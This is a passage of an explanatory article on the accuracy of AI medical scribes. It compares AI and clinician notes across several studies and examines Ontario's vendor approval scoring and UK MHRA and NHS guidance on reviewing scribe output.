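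If each later doctor had an independent one-in-three chance of correcting an inherited error, the error would survive three doctors about 30% of the time ((2/3)³). The real chance of correction may well be lower, because later doctors were not at the first visit.

### AI notes beside human notes

Errors in AI drafts would matter less if clinicians made as many in their own notes. In the largest recent comparison of note quality, people wrote better notes than AI scribes. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people (physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers) wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten aspects of quality without knowing who or what had written each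 one.

The human notes scored higher in all five cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was widest for a patient with acute back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' notes scored 20.3. Averaged over all the cases, the scribes trailed most on thoroughness (by 1.23 points on a five-point scale), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). No other aspect had a gap above 1.03, so the average difference in total score was at most about 10.5 points, less than half the gap in the back pain case.

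These scores measure much more than hallucination. A note can lose points for poor organisation or missing details without containing anything false, and a well-organised note with one invented allergy could still score well. So although the scribes also scored lower for accuracy, the study does not show that they made more false statements than people did.

The human scores may also not represent everyday notes, because the participants could concentrate on a recording without a patient to talk to. In the Gold Coast trial, Memon and colleagues compared 18 AI drafts with notes that clinicians had written for the same real visits. The AI drafts scored 37.1 out of 40 on a related scale, and the clinicians' notes scored 34.6. The drafts were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 compared with 4.83 out of 5). One senior clinician from the project team did all the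 scoring, so this result deserves less weight than one from 30 blinded raters.

Human notes contain false findings too, but Palm and colleagues' reviewers reported them in fewer physicians' notes than AI notes. In a survey of Gold Coast clinicians, 47% of the 43 respondents reported AI hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking histories.

The benefits are real but smaller than some users believe. Harvey and colleagues found that frequent users in Hawaii spent 5.63 minutes on each visit's notes, down from 7.14. That saved almost 14 minutes a day, although many clinicians reported saving hours a week. Users also reported less mental effort. The share reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, but that change could be due to chance, and the study had no control group.

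A clinic can add only so much checking before it loses the time the scribe saves. At 1.5 minutes saved per visit, two more minutes of checking each note would take more time than the scribe saves. A clinic might still accept that if doctors can give patients more attention, but saving time would no longer be a reason to buy the product.

### What buyers and regulators require

A buyer can reduce the burden on clinicians by choosing a scribe that makes fewer errors. Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it approved scribes for its health providers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the approval process. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran the process with health bodies. Every vendor received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes.

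All 20 approved vendors produced notes with at least one kind of inaccuracy. Nine fabricated content, such as a therapy referral, blood tests or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key mental health details in at least one of the two tests.

These figures are shares of products, not error rates per note. Because every product processed the same recordings, a single unclear drug name could have caused all twelve drug errors. But the setup favored the vendors, who produced the notes on their own premises and only had to attest that they hadn't edited them. A vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

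The inaccuracies cost vendors little in the scoring. The table shows some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Approved vendors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 45 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| All criteria | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the total score, about an eighth as much as having a presence in Ontario. Vendors needed 371 points for approval, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor whose notes scored zero for accuracy could still have reached 510.

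Ontario again relied on clinicians to catch errors. OntarioMD, one of the bodies involved, told doctors to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation. It would record who accepted the note, but a doctor can tick a box without reading anything. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partly agreed with the other. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations.

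In Britain, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician reviews its output. The regulator set out its position on July 29, 2026, in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, for a clinician to review and edit, is not a medical device. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and so is one that saves notes and orders tests without review. A summarising tool also becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

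An occasional invented diagnosis does not by itself make a scribe a medical device, because the classification depends on what the maker intends the product to do. The MHRA expects makers of scribes that are medical devices to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before relying on warnings. This guidance does not cover the safe use of other scribes.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives much of the responsibility for those products to the organisation that uses them. The organisation must prepare a safety case and hazard log under DCB0160, the NHS standard for deploying health software, and check that the supplier has met the matching standard for manufacturers. It must also assess data protection, train staff and make sure users approve the output before anyone acts on it. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology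 products* (2026), a letter co-signed by the MHRA, asks boards to consider automation bias and set up clear incident reporting.

techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomes the clarity of the device guidance on behalf of the technology industry. The Royal College of Physicians, or RCP, objects that it puts responsibility on individual clinicians and NHS trusts instead of sharing it within a regulated framework. The objection has force, because nobody has measured how many of a scribe's errors a busy clinician catches.

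NHS organisations could begin to measure how many errors clinicians' review removes and how many it misses. The guidance already tells them to audit notes and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. An audit would need to compare the draft, the signed note and the recording of the same visit before the software deletes the audio.
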